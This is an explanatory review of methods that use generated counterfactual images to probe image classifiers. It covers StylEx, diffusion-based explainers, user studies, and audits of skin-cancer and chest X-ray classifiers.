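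Average accuracy rose in 15 of 16 combinations of dataset, classifier and existing method, by up to two percentage points, and fell by 0.13 points in the other. The gains for rare classes were sometimes much larger. In one ten-class test, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 69.9% on the rare classes and fell from 93.9% to 92.2% on the common ones.

Chen and colleagues retrained their eyeglasses classifier on a mixture of 80% real and 20% generated images. Accuracy on held-out generated images rose from 93.5% to 100%, while accuracy on real photographs stayed at 99.7%. Retraining therefore repaired the errors the tool had found without lowering accuracy on real photographs. But the classifier had little room to improve on those photographs, so the experiment can't show whether the repair helps in practice.

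The labelling problem disappears for detectors of AI-generated images, because every image from a generator can be correctly labelled fake, however strange it looks. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes a detector retrained on fakes from near its own decision boundary. The first round of retraining raised its average balanced accuracy, which gives real and fake images equal weight, by 14.6%. Two further rounds added only 1.3% and 0.7%.

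## StylEx and the visible features that change a classifier's answer

A borderline image seldom shows which feature changed the classifier's answer. If a tester follows a path in latent space from a photograph of a cat to one of a dog, the ears fold, the pupils become rounder, the mouth opens and the muzzle lengthens. All of these features have changed a little by the time the score crosses the threshold. The classifier might depend on all of them or on the ears alone, and the borderline image could look the same in either case.

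*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) presents StylEx, a system designed to change one visible feature of an image at a time and measure the effect on a classifier's score. StylEx trains a generator specifically for the classifier under study, then searches it for the features that affect the score most. Heatmaps, an older kind of explanation, colour the parts of an image that most affect the score. A heatmap can mark a cat's eyes as important, but it can't show whether the eyes' size, shape or colour matters.

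### Training a generator around the classifier

StylEx uses StyleGAN2, the kind of generator whose layers Mimicry mixes. Each layer converts the intermediate latent vector w into numbers called style coordinates, which control what that layer draws. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman had earlier found that a single style coordinate often controls a single visible feature.

An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns to generate realistic images without any information from the classifier, so its coordinates may control features that the classifier ignores and miss features that it depends on. StylEx includes the classifier in training but keeps it fixed while the generator G, an encoder E and the GAN's discriminator learn together.

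In each training step, the encoder turns a real image x into a latent vector E(x), and StylEx appends the classifier's output for that image, C(x). The generator then reconstructs the image from the combined vector, giving x′ = G[E(x), C(x)]. Because the style coordinates depend partly on the classifier's output, more of them come to control features that affect that output.

Training minimises the sum of four penalties:

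L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

L_adv is the usual GAN penalty for fake-looking images. L_reg, also standard in StyleGAN2, encourages steps of equal size in latent space to change the image by similar amounts. L_rec, which makes the reconstruction resemble the original, is the sum of the differences in their pixel values, their appearance as measured by a neural network (LPIPS), and their latent vectors, E(x) and E(x′).

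The last penalty, L_cls, keeps the classifier's answer the same on the reconstruction. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

L_cls = Σ p′ · ln(p′ / p)

The sum runs over the classes, where p is the classifier's probability for a class on the original image and p′ is its probability for that class on the reconstruction. In an invented example, the classifier gives a leaf a 90% probability of being diseased. If the reconstruction also gets 90%, the penalty is zero. At 80% it is about 0.04, and at 20%, where the answer has changed to "healthy", it is about 1.36. A reconstruction that looks right but loses the signs of disease therefore gets a large penalty. To reduce this penalty, training has to send gradients back through the classifier, so StylEx needs access to the classifier's internals.

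### Ranking features with AttFind

The search procedure, AttFind, then looks for the style coordinates that affect the classifier most. To find what makes a cat-or-dog classifier output "dog", it starts with photographs that the classifier classifies as cats. For each photograph, it changes one coordinate at a time, first raising it by a fixed amount and then lowering it. It generates an image for each change and records how much the "dog" logit changes. A logit is the raw score that a classifier computes before converting it into a probability.

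AttFind averages each coordinate's effect over all the photographs. If raising and lowering a coordinate both increase the average score, AttFind ignores that coordinate, because the direction of the effect is inconsistent. It puts the coordinate with the largest average effect at the top of the list. It then sets aside the photographs on which changing that coordinate raised the score by more than a chosen cut-off, and repeats the ranking on the rest. It stops when no photographs remain or the list is long enough.

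Here is an invented example with four cat photographs, three coordinates and a cut-off of 1. The numbers are increases in the "dog" score.

| Photograph | Folded ears | Open mouth | Rounder pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

AttFind lists folded ears first and sets A and B aside. Rounder pupils had the second-highest average, but mostly because of those two photographs. On C and D, opening the mouth raises the score by 1.35 on average and rounding the pupils by only 0.3, so AttFind lists the open mouth second. No photographs remain, so the search stops without listing the pupils. A feature missing from the list can therefore affect the classifier, if it mainly matters for photographs that another feature already accounts for.

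The list describes the classifier's behaviour over many images. For a single image, Lang and colleagues use either of two methods. The first ranks the listed features by their separate effects on that image. For one face, the five features that most affected a classifier of perceived age differed from those with the largest average effect. The second method adds changes one at a time, choosing whichever has the most effect given those already made, until the classifier's answer changes. In one picture of a leaf, three changes that each had little effect together changed the answer.

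### What people recognised and how often the answer changed

Lang and colleagues first checked whether people could recognise the features. For each classifier, they made short animations of the top six features changing. Participants saw two animations of one feature, then chose which of two more animations showed the same feature, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 98% of the time for perceived age, 96% for perceived gender, 93% for cats and dogs and 92% for plant leaves. With coordinates chosen by Wu and colleagues' earlier method, they were right 85%, 78%, 65% and 91% of the time.

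In a second test, other participants used one to four words to describe the change they saw. All of them used the word "glasses" for the top feature of the age classifier. Both tests measured whether people could see what changed. Participants did not have to predict what the classifier would do with a new image, which is a harder test of an explanation.

The researchers then counted how often they could change the classifier's answer by altering at most ten features, using 1,000 randomly chosen images per classifier. They compared StylEx with AttFind and with Wu and colleagues' method of choosing coordinates, both applied to an ordinary StyleGAN2.

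| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' method | AttFind, ordinary generator | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or diseased leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

For faces, AttFind accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and training the generator with the classifier adds less than one percentage point. An ordinary generator already draws glasses, grey hair and moustaches, so AttFind only has to find them. Training with the classifier helps much more for leaves and wild cats, and for retinas the improvement depends entirely on it.

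The retina classifier detects diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. One known sign is hard exudates, which are small, bright deposits. When Lang and colleagues trained the generator without the classifier, all the retinas it produced fell into the "healthy" class. This is probably because the deposits cover few pixels, so leaving them out barely affects the pixel difference, and an image of a healthy retina is still realistic.

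A search with this generator would find no crossing, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the classifier's answer is very stable. The same could happen with any method that relies on a generator trained without the classifier, including Mimicry, even if the generator's pictures are realistic. Checking that reconstructions keep their label, as Vlassopoulos and colleagues advise, would expose the problem if the tester included real images from every class.

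The 100% figure also needs careful interpretation because it measures only how often the classifier's answer changed. A generator trained on a classifier's output could learn to draw patterns that affect the classifier but mean nothing to a doctor. The top features in the published examples match known signs of disease, but the user study did not include retinal images. Judging such features takes medical expertise, so a later audit of skin-cancer classifiers turned to dermatologists.

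For cats and dogs, ten features were usually too few because the two animals differ in so many ways. With 40 features, StylEx changed the classifier's answer for 94% of images. But an explanation that changes 40 features at once has much the same problem as the path from cat to dog.

In *Introducing StylEx* (2022), Lang and Mosseri caution that the method "explains a classifier, not reality". If glasses make the classifier more likely to label a face as older, that may reflect which people wore glasses in its training data. They suggest using such findings to look for biases, then adding training images that counteract them.

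### What other researchers could reproduce

Google published the AttFind code but not the code for training the generator, which depended on internal software. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt the system in a different programming framework and loaded Google's trained weights for the age classifier. They ran AttFind on 250 faces and found the same top four features: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour.

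They also repeated both user studies, with 30 people in each. Participants matched the animations correctly 97.8% of the time for perceived age and 94% for perceived gender, very close to the original figures. In the description test, at least 70% of participants used the same word for eight of the ten features. The exceptions were a change to the teeth, for which only 30% used the most common word, and a change in skin brightness, for which 37% did. Some of the animations came from the original researchers, so these results are stronger evidence about how people see the features than about whether another team would find them.

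Van de Geijn and colleagues could not test the effect of training the generator with the classifier in their replication. The test requires training at least two generators, and training the original took about a week on eight graphics processors. They tried a much smaller version of the test on tiny images of the digits 8 and 9, but training was unstable and sometimes got stuck. In the run whose reconstructions they published, the classifier always answered "8", so the generator had effectively learned without a classifier. The contrast between 0% and 100% on retinal images therefore still rested on the original experiment.

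A second team, van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), wrote their own training code and trained generators on three datasets at reduced resolution. Their study of 54 people supported the original claims, though they say that people could identify the features only "to a certain degree". They don't consider their results directly comparable with the original because their images were much poorer. They also found that an image became less realistic as they changed more of its features, which is another reason to distrust explanations that need 40 changes.

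### Diffusion models that need no new generator

StylEx's main practical weakness is that it requires training a generator for every classifier. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) avoids this with DiffEx, a method that uses an existing diffusion model to edit images according to text. First, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, generates a list of features from sample images, arranged from general to specific, such as facial hair, then beard, then goatee. The diffusion model adds each general feature to a set of images, and DiffEx averages the classifier's scores. It keeps the features with the highest scores, tries their subtypes, and continues with a subtype only if it scores higher than the broader feature.

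DiffEx showed that adding a collar made a cat-versus-dog classifier much more likely to answer "dog", perhaps because more dogs than cats wore one in the training photographs. It can handle whole scenes, such as a street or a plate of food, whereas StylEx works on single subjects such as a face or a leaf. But DiffEx can only test the features on its list, so unlike StylEx, it can't find one that nobody has thought to name. DiffEx's top ten features for retinal scans include glaucoma and cataract, which are diagnoses, so a doctor would still want to know which visible sign of glaucoma had affected the score.

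Kazimi and colleagues asked 35 people to choose, from four options, the feature that best explained an edited picture of a bird. People chose correctly 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with a heatmap. But the DiffEx images, unlike the StylEx images, came with the name of the feature, so the comparison mostly measures how much a label helps.

To separate features more cleanly, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends changing only one concept in each counterfactual image. It also recommends making several images that together cover everything the classifier relies on. In an example from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), a classifier changed its answer from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair became darker, but also when the face gained a beard. Someone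 who saw only the image with darker hair would think the classifier was working properly.

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, produce such sets of images quickly. They use a large pretrained image model to turn a picture into a vector z, and split the vector space into directions that each correspond, ideally, to one feature. They also fit a linear classifier with weights w that imitates the one under study. To cross its boundary by changing only feature k, they add to z a multiple of that feature's direction, v:

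z′ = z − 2 · (w·z / w·v) · v

Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives w·z′ = −w·z, so the new vector gets the opposite score and lies just as far from the boundary on the other side. The formula gives z′ without a step-by-step search, and a diffusion model then turns z′ into a picture. Feature k makes a poor explanation if the classifier hardly responds to it, because w·v is then close to zero, the step becomes very large, and the resulting picture is unlikely to look natural.

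They tested this on a classifier that was meant to judge the brightness of a small square but had learned to use the background, because the two matched in 98% of the training images. Their method generated about 64 images a second, against roughly 0.02 for the most accurate older method. To exclude adversarial examples, they counted a changed answer only if a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first, also changed its answer. The new method succeeded 17.5% of the time, the slow one 36%, and three others 6.5% or less. Retraining on the new method's images still closed 76–83% of the gap between the faulty classifier's accuracy and 100%, compared with 89% for the slow method.

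In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) let the user switch named concepts on or off and confine the edit to the most relevant parts of the image. On photographs of celebrities, their method changed the classifier's answer at least as often as earlier diffusion methods and kept the images closer to the originals.

### Do these explanations help people predict a classifier?

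Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this using two classifiers and 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One classifier labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

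One of the researchers' five kinds of explanation was a path across the decision boundary. To build it, they generated 10,000 altered versions of an input and picked the one that got the opposite answer with the fewest edits. Students then saw the edits made one at a time, with the classifier's score after each. For example, the classifier's answer for one review changed from positive to negative once "bittersweet" had been changed to "sappy", "form" to "link" and "rich" to "unique".

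The study used two tests. In the first, students looked at 16 examples with the classifier's answers and predicted its answers on new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the second, they saw an input with the classifier's answer and predicted its answer for an altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer. The classifier was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the correct answers.

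Before seeing explanations, students predicted about 63% of answers correctly for reviews and 71% for income. The table shows the change in percentage points after they saw the explanations, grouped by type of data and then by test. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Explanation | Reviews | Income | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path across the boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
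| Weights for words or facts (LIME) | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Rule that nearly guarantees the answer (Anchor) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Most similar stored example (Prototype) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The boundary paths gave no clear benefit in either test or on either type of data, but the study was too small to rule one out. For reviews, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 11. The 2,166 responses came from only 39 sessions, spread over ten combinations of explanation and data. The paths consisted of word substitutions that no reviewer would write, so a better text generator might produce more helpful paths.

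Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for the classifier's answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. This is a problem for any method whose main evidence is that people find its explanations clear.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested counterfactual images on people. They invented two block-shaped animals that differ in the position of their legs, and trained a classifier on pictures in which colour and block shape also hinted at which animal was shown. Participants had to say which of five features mattered to the classifier. One group saw rows of generated images in which the classifier's score gradually changed. Another saw only 50 ordinary pictures, sorted by score. After exclusions, these two groups had 62 and 71 people.

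The first group got 84.5% of the answers right and the second 80.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups differed more on two of the features. The generated images helped people notice that colour mattered (82% against 59%), but made them worse at recognising that the background did not (79% against 96%). The background colour shifted very slightly along each row, and 12 people who noticed this concluded that it was relevant. Each row followed a single line across the boundary, so several features could change together, which is the problem StylEx tries to solve. Changing one feature at a time might have prevented the mistake, but the StylEx user studies didn't test for this mistake.

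A larger recent experiment used house prices instead of images. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) gave 236 people descriptions of houses and an AI model's price estimates. Some participants got no explanation, some got a score for each feature's importance, some saw a single counterfactual (an altered house that would have received a different estimate), and some saw a range of values for each feature.

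Single counterfactuals did not significantly improve people's own price estimates compared with no explanation, but ranges did, perhaps because they describe a whole region across the boundary instead of one point. When participants later predicted the model's estimates for new houses without help, no kind of explanation made a significant difference. Yet people who had seen ranges were more willing to leave the decision to the model when they had the full description of a house. That was usually sensible in this experiment, since people who relied on themselves tended to make larger errors, but with a faulty model it would lead them to accept the model's mistakes.

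## An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

Some classifiers estimate from a photograph whether a mole is a melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. Anyone can see that a mole is darker in one picture than in another, but it takes a doctor to judge whether the difference should affect a diagnosis. These classifiers can depend on things that no doctor would consider. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which surgical ink on the skin raised a certified classifier's melanoma scores. The share of harmless lesions it correctly identified as harmless fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

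Someone had to think of testing ink to find that fault. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues wanted a method that could also find features nobody had thought to test. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a 2023 preprint published later that year in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, they trained generators to redraw skin lesions so that a classifier's answer changed, then asked dermatologists how the new images differed.

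### The classifiers and how the auditors obtained them

The audit covered five classifiers, two of them consumer apps. Some were trained on ordinary photographs and others on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

| Classifier | What it is | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of an academic classifier known for "dermatologist-level" results | Both kinds |
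| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic classifier, a later version of which has European approval | Ordinary photographs |
| Scanoma | Consumer smartphone app | Unpublished |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Consumer smartphone app | Unpublished |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller rebuild of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition | Dermoscopic images |

Like StylEx, the method needs access to a classifier's internals. DeGrave and colleagues took the model files from the two apps' Android versions and rebuilt the models in their own software. On 1,000 test images, the rebuilt Scanoma's outputs correlated at 0.99 with the original's, and the rebuilt SSCD network's outputs matched exactly. The competition winner combined 90 networks, too many to audit, so the researchers retrained a version with three.

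The developers of several other well-known classifiers declined to share their models. ModelDerm's developers withheld their latest version because they planned to commercialise it. The audit therefore leaves out some of the systems that doctors and patients would most want to know about.

All five classifiers were meant to distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them, such as ordinary moles. The auditors first tested them on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics that could not have been in any classifier's training data. None performed satisfactorily. The test was hard because it included many rare conditions, a wide range of skin tones, and lesions that had worried a doctor enough to take a biopsy. The results showed that the classifiers made mistakes but did not explain why.

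### Two opposed versions of each lesion

To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues adapted a technique called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which Singla and colleagues had introduced in 2020. It trains a GAN around a fixed classifier. The generator G receives a real image x and a target level c, a whole number from 0 to 9, and has to redraw the image so that the classifier's score is close to

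c/10 + 0.05

The target score is 0.05 at level 0, 0.15 at level 1, and so on up to 0.95 at level 9. Going through the levels in order gradually exaggerates whatever raises the classifier's score.

Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

L = L_GAN + 3 · L_rec + L_f

L_GAN penalises images that look fake. L_f measures how far the classifier's score is from the target, using the same KL divergence as StylEx. L_rec keeps the new image close to the original and has two parts. If the target is the image's existing score, the generator should return the image unchanged. If the generator has redrawn the image for a different target, a second pass with the original score as the target should recover the original. In both cases the penalty is the difference in pixel values.

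The auditors chose the weight of 3 on L_rec by eye. The technique's inventors had suggested 100, and the auditors lowered it step by step until they could see differences between the two extreme versions, while the images still resembled the originals.

The audit used ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. The first collection, ISIC, had 20,260 dermoscopic images, and the second, Fitzpatrick17k, had 889 ordinary photographs. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor. A single generator for all five classifiers would have needed less computation, but as StylEx's retina result showed, a generator trained without the classifier can miss the signs of disease.

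For each real image, the auditors generated a version at level 0 and another at level 9. In one example, Scanoma gave the original lesion a score of 0.82, the "benign" version 0.08 and the "malignant" version 0.94. At a threshold of 0.5, the two versions are on opposite sides of the decision boundary. The malignant version had a darker lesion and more brown spots on the surrounding skin.

The dermatologists compared these two generated versions with each other, not with the original. This cancels out any change that the generator makes to every image, leaving the differences that go with the change in score. For example, if a generator blurs away fine hairs in every image, someone comparing the original with the malignant version might conclude that the lack of hair made the classifier suspect melanoma. Comparing the two generated versions avoids this mistake because the hairs are missing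 from both.

This comparison doesn't remove a misleading change that appears in only one of the two versions. DeGrave and colleagues showed that the original technique could produce such changes. They trained a classifier on images without dots, so it had not learned to respond to one. They put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generator. The original technique changed the dot between the benign and malignant versions, which would have led an auditor to think the classifier used it.

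The GAN's discriminator caused this. In the original technique, it compared each generated image with real images that had received a similar score from the classifier. Most high-scoring real images were melanomas and therefore had dots, so the discriminator rewarded the generator for drawing dots in its high-scoring images. The auditors' version compares generated images with real images of any score. With this change, the generator no longer altered the dot.

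### What the dermatologists saw

Before anyone looked for differences, the auditors discarded pairs whose two versions were on the same side of the threshold. Two dermatologists then rejected images with visible defects. An original stayed in the study only if its pairs passed both checks for all five classifiers, so that the classifiers could be compared fairly on the same lesions. This left 92 ordinary photographs, and the auditors used 100 dermoscopic images to roughly match that number, which made 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The screening also restricted the findings to lesions that all the generators could draw well.

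The same two dermatologists, who were authors of the study, examined the pairs independently. They didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which version was malignant, and the pairs came in random order. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and then listed the differences. For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. The team then grouped these descriptions into a standard list, which the dermatologists could still add to. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so the full study would have taken each of them about 24 hours.

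A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and both kinds of image, and it appeared in most pairs. The table shows how this and other features affected the classifiers.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers' answers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Yes |
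| Irregular network of pigment | Towards malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Usually towards malignant, most prominent for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Towards malignant for some, benign for others | Not in diagnostic guidelines, but may indicate sun damage |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on ordinary photographs | No established use |
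| Visible grooves in surrounding skin | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm, seldom a factor for the others | No established use |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Towards benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma | No established use |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant on ordinary photographs | No established use |

Features of the lesion mostly affected the classifiers' predictions in the same way, but features of the surrounding skin, such as pinkness, affected them differently. The pinkness usually covered the whole image evenly, which suggested a difference in lighting or colour balance rather than inflamed skin. Two apps could therefore give a patient opposite answers because of the lighting in a photo.

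When asked which image in a pair looked more like melanoma, the dermatologists usually chose the same one as the classifier. The exception was ModelDerm, which had never trained on dermoscopic images and agreed with the dermatologists on those less often than chance would predict. Scanoma agreed with them most often, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma, so responding to the same features as a doctor evidently doesn't guarantee accurate diagnosis.

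The pairs also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant partly because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. Another false alarm was harder to defend, since Scanoma's score depended partly on a lack of visible grooves in the surrounding skin.

Heatmaps would probably have missed most of this. The auditors tried three kinds and learned only that one classifier might be relying on the lesion. Heatmaps show which pixels affect a classifier's output, but a colour cast covers the entire image, and a lesion's darkness and its number of colours occupy the same pixels.

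### Changing the colour of real photographs

All of these findings came from generated images and could reflect properties of the generators, so DeGrave and colleagues tested one finding without a generator. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed amount, using a standard colour system that separates hue from lightness. They repeated this for hues all around the colour wheel and recorded the average change in each classifier's score.

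The scores moved in the directions predicted from the generated pairs. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma scored them as more malignant. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. A drop of that size would move the same lesion from 0.6 to 0.43, below a threshold of 0.5.

The colour-shift test is stronger evidence than the generated images alone because the auditors knew exactly what they had changed. A generated pair may contain differences too faint for a dermatologist to notice, as adversarial examples do, and one of those could be changing the score. The colour shift was a simple calculation that did not depend on the classifier. The test also used every image in the collection, not just those that passed the screening, and its results could have contradicted the audit's predictions.

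DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), reports that repeating the test with two other methods of shifting colour gave consistent results. But colour was the only feature the team could check like this. They knew of no reliable way to add a pigment network or remove skin grooves without altering something else, so the findings about those features still depend on the generators.

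Reassuringly, retraining a generator for Scanoma from scratch produced the same main differences. The team released the trained generators in *Dermatology AI audit* (2023) so that others can examine them, but could not redistribute the two apps' models.

### Skin tone, lighting and other limits

Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the ordinary photographs, and it always made the classifiers' answers more malignant. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. This finding is the least settled, because the classifiers might be giving more malignant scores to people with dark skin or responding to poor lighting, which also makes skin look darker in a photograph.

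DeGrave tried to separate the two explanations by changing the brightness of real photographs in three ways. The results conflicted, unlike those of the colour tests, so the question remains open. Either explanation could disadvantage patients with dark skin, because many cameras are designed to expose light skin correctly, and they do worse with dark skin.

The auditors acknowledge several other limits. The audit would miss features that seldom appear in the images, such as stitches. Generators of this type are poor at making large changes of shape, so the audit may also have missed classifiers relying on the size of a lesion. A classifier might also use a pattern that people have no word for. The audit can't show whether two features have a greater effect together than separately. The dermatologists usually agreed on whether a feature mattered and in which direction, but not on how often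 it appeared, so the frequencies are only a rough guide to importance.

The audit also doesn't map the whole decision boundary. It covers only realistic images of skin, and for each image it follows only one path across the boundary. If either a darker lesion or a more ragged edge would change the classification, a generator that has learned to darken lesions may never produce the ragged edge. *DISSECT* (2021), which presents a method for finding several distinct paths, makes the same criticism of the original progressive exaggeration technique.

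These limits concern what the audit could miss; the dependence on colour is well supported. It matters most for the consumer apps, whose users take photographs with different phones and in different lighting. DeGrave and colleagues advise regulators to check that the images used to evaluate a classifier resemble those it will receive in practice, and to compare its performance across cameras, lighting and skin tones. According to Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no image-based AI model for dermatology by February of that year. Some models had been approved in Europe, and many apps were already available to consumers.

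### Auditing classifiers with known answers

The colour test checked one finding. Rahman and colleagues tested whether an audit with generated images finds the right features in general, using classifiers for which they already knew the correct answer.

Their generator was a diffusion model with seven controls, one for each feature on a checklist doctors use for dermoscopic images. Moving a control from 0 to 1 was supposed to add one feature, such as irregular pigmentation, while the rest of the image stayed the same. They then trained classifiers, each to detect a single feature instead of melanoma. If the audit worked, the control for that classifier's feature should have the largest effect on its score.

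The first attempt failed, although the audit may well have been right. The audit found that one of the test classifiers, which was meant to detect a blue-white veil, responded more to blood vessels and pigmentation. A clear veil was so rare in the images that the "high veil" and "low veil" training groups barely differed in veil. They differed much more in blood vessels, so the classifier had probably learned to detect those.

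The researchers then built better test classifiers, using pairs of training images that differed strongly in one feature and hardly at all in the other six. The audit identified the correct feature for all 16 of these classifiers, which covered four features. TCAV, an older method that doesn't generate images, identified 11. With a separate labelling model, the result was the same for three of the features (12 out of 12 correct), but there were too few suitable pairs to test the fourth.

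The researchers also trained 18 classifiers on images whose melanoma labels they had shuffled at random. The audit still found statistically significant increases in score in 13% of the tests on these classifiers, and pigmentation had the largest effect on 11 of the 18. The scores did change, but not because the classifiers had learned anything about melanoma, since the shuffled labels contained no information about it.

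This weakens the earlier audit's evidence that all five classifiers had learned to treat darker pigmentation as a sign of melanoma. Darker pigmentation ranked first for all five, but darkening a lesion is a large change to the image, and even a classifier that has learned nothing about melanoma may respond to it, so the size of the response is more informative than its rank.

By that measure, the results support the conclusion. Adding pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection of images and all six trained on another. The average effect, relative to the normal spread of each classifier's scores, was about four times as large as in the shuffled classifiers. Rahman and colleagues also confirmed that colour alone changed the scores. However, they did not ask dermatologists to examine the images, which were only 128 by 128 pixels.

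At first, about 80% of a test set of images from their generator had an average colour outside the normal range for real images. Correcting the starting noise reduced this to between 7% and 13%. Without that correction, an audit of colour would have been badly misleading. The generator's controls also interfered with one another. The pigmentation control increased the blue-white veil more than it increased pigmentation, according to the model that measured both. A further analysis suggested that the veil accounted for only a small part of the control's effect on the melanoma score, but most of the variation in the scores remained unexplained.

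*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues for avoiding generators because of such problems. When a generated image changes a classifier's answer, it can be hard to tell whether the change reflects the decision boundary, the generator's training or a defect in the image. The paper proposes a method that searches, without a generative model, for an image close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class, even if it is not the most realistic. This removes the generator as a source of error, but a less realistic image may contain changes that doctors cannot name.

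### Chest X-rays and the spread of the method

Researchers have since audited classifiers in other branches of medicine. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes applying StylEx to classifiers for eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) edited chest X-rays to test whether classifiers use one disease as a shortcut for detecting another.

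They started with X-rays in which radiologists had found nothing wrong. They made six new versions of each, adding a different finding every time, such as fluid around the lungs or a lung mass. They then gave the images to four existing models that score X-rays for many diseases at once. Adding one disease changed the scores for the others in all four models. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seemed to have learned, in part, that sick people tend to have several things wrong with them.

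Some of those higher scores may have been correct. A radiologist and a radiology resident had checked 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. For the six findings used in the audit, the requested disease was present in 89–99% of cases. But an unrequested enlarged heart also appeared in at least a third of the images for every other disease, and a model that reported it in those images was right. The two readers seldom saw an unrequested hernia, so unrequested findings can't explain why adding fluid to the lungs also raised the hernia score.

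Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on both real and edited X-rays. On two collections, it separated sick from healthy patients 3–19% better than a model trained only on the real X-rays. On X-rays from other hospitals, it did 1–11% better for five of six diseases. It relied much less on the shortcut but learned a weaker one in the opposite direction. Because each edited image had only one added disease, the new model tended to miss a second disease after finding a first.

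These audits also require less training than they used to. The dermatology audit needed up to a month of training for each generator, while RoentMod combines two existing models without further training and edits an X-ray in under two seconds. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing generator to a new hospital's images, in one case using only 10% of the available training data. Xing, Rasal and colleagues report that the generated images can reveal shortcuts in a classifier and help correct them.

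## Comparing machine decisions with human judgement on generated faces and digits

A handwritten digit counts as a 4 if people read it as a 4. No independent test can check that label, whereas a biopsy can show whether a mole is a melanoma regardless of how a classifier or dermatologist judges the photograph. For tasks like digit recognition, a good classifier should change its answer where people change theirs.

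Ordinary test images reveal little about whether a classifier's decisions match human judgement. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, explain that accurate classifiers mostly agree with one another on images that resemble their training data. Few real digits lie between a 4 and a 9, and no photograph shows a person halfway between two others, but a generative model can produce both kinds of image.

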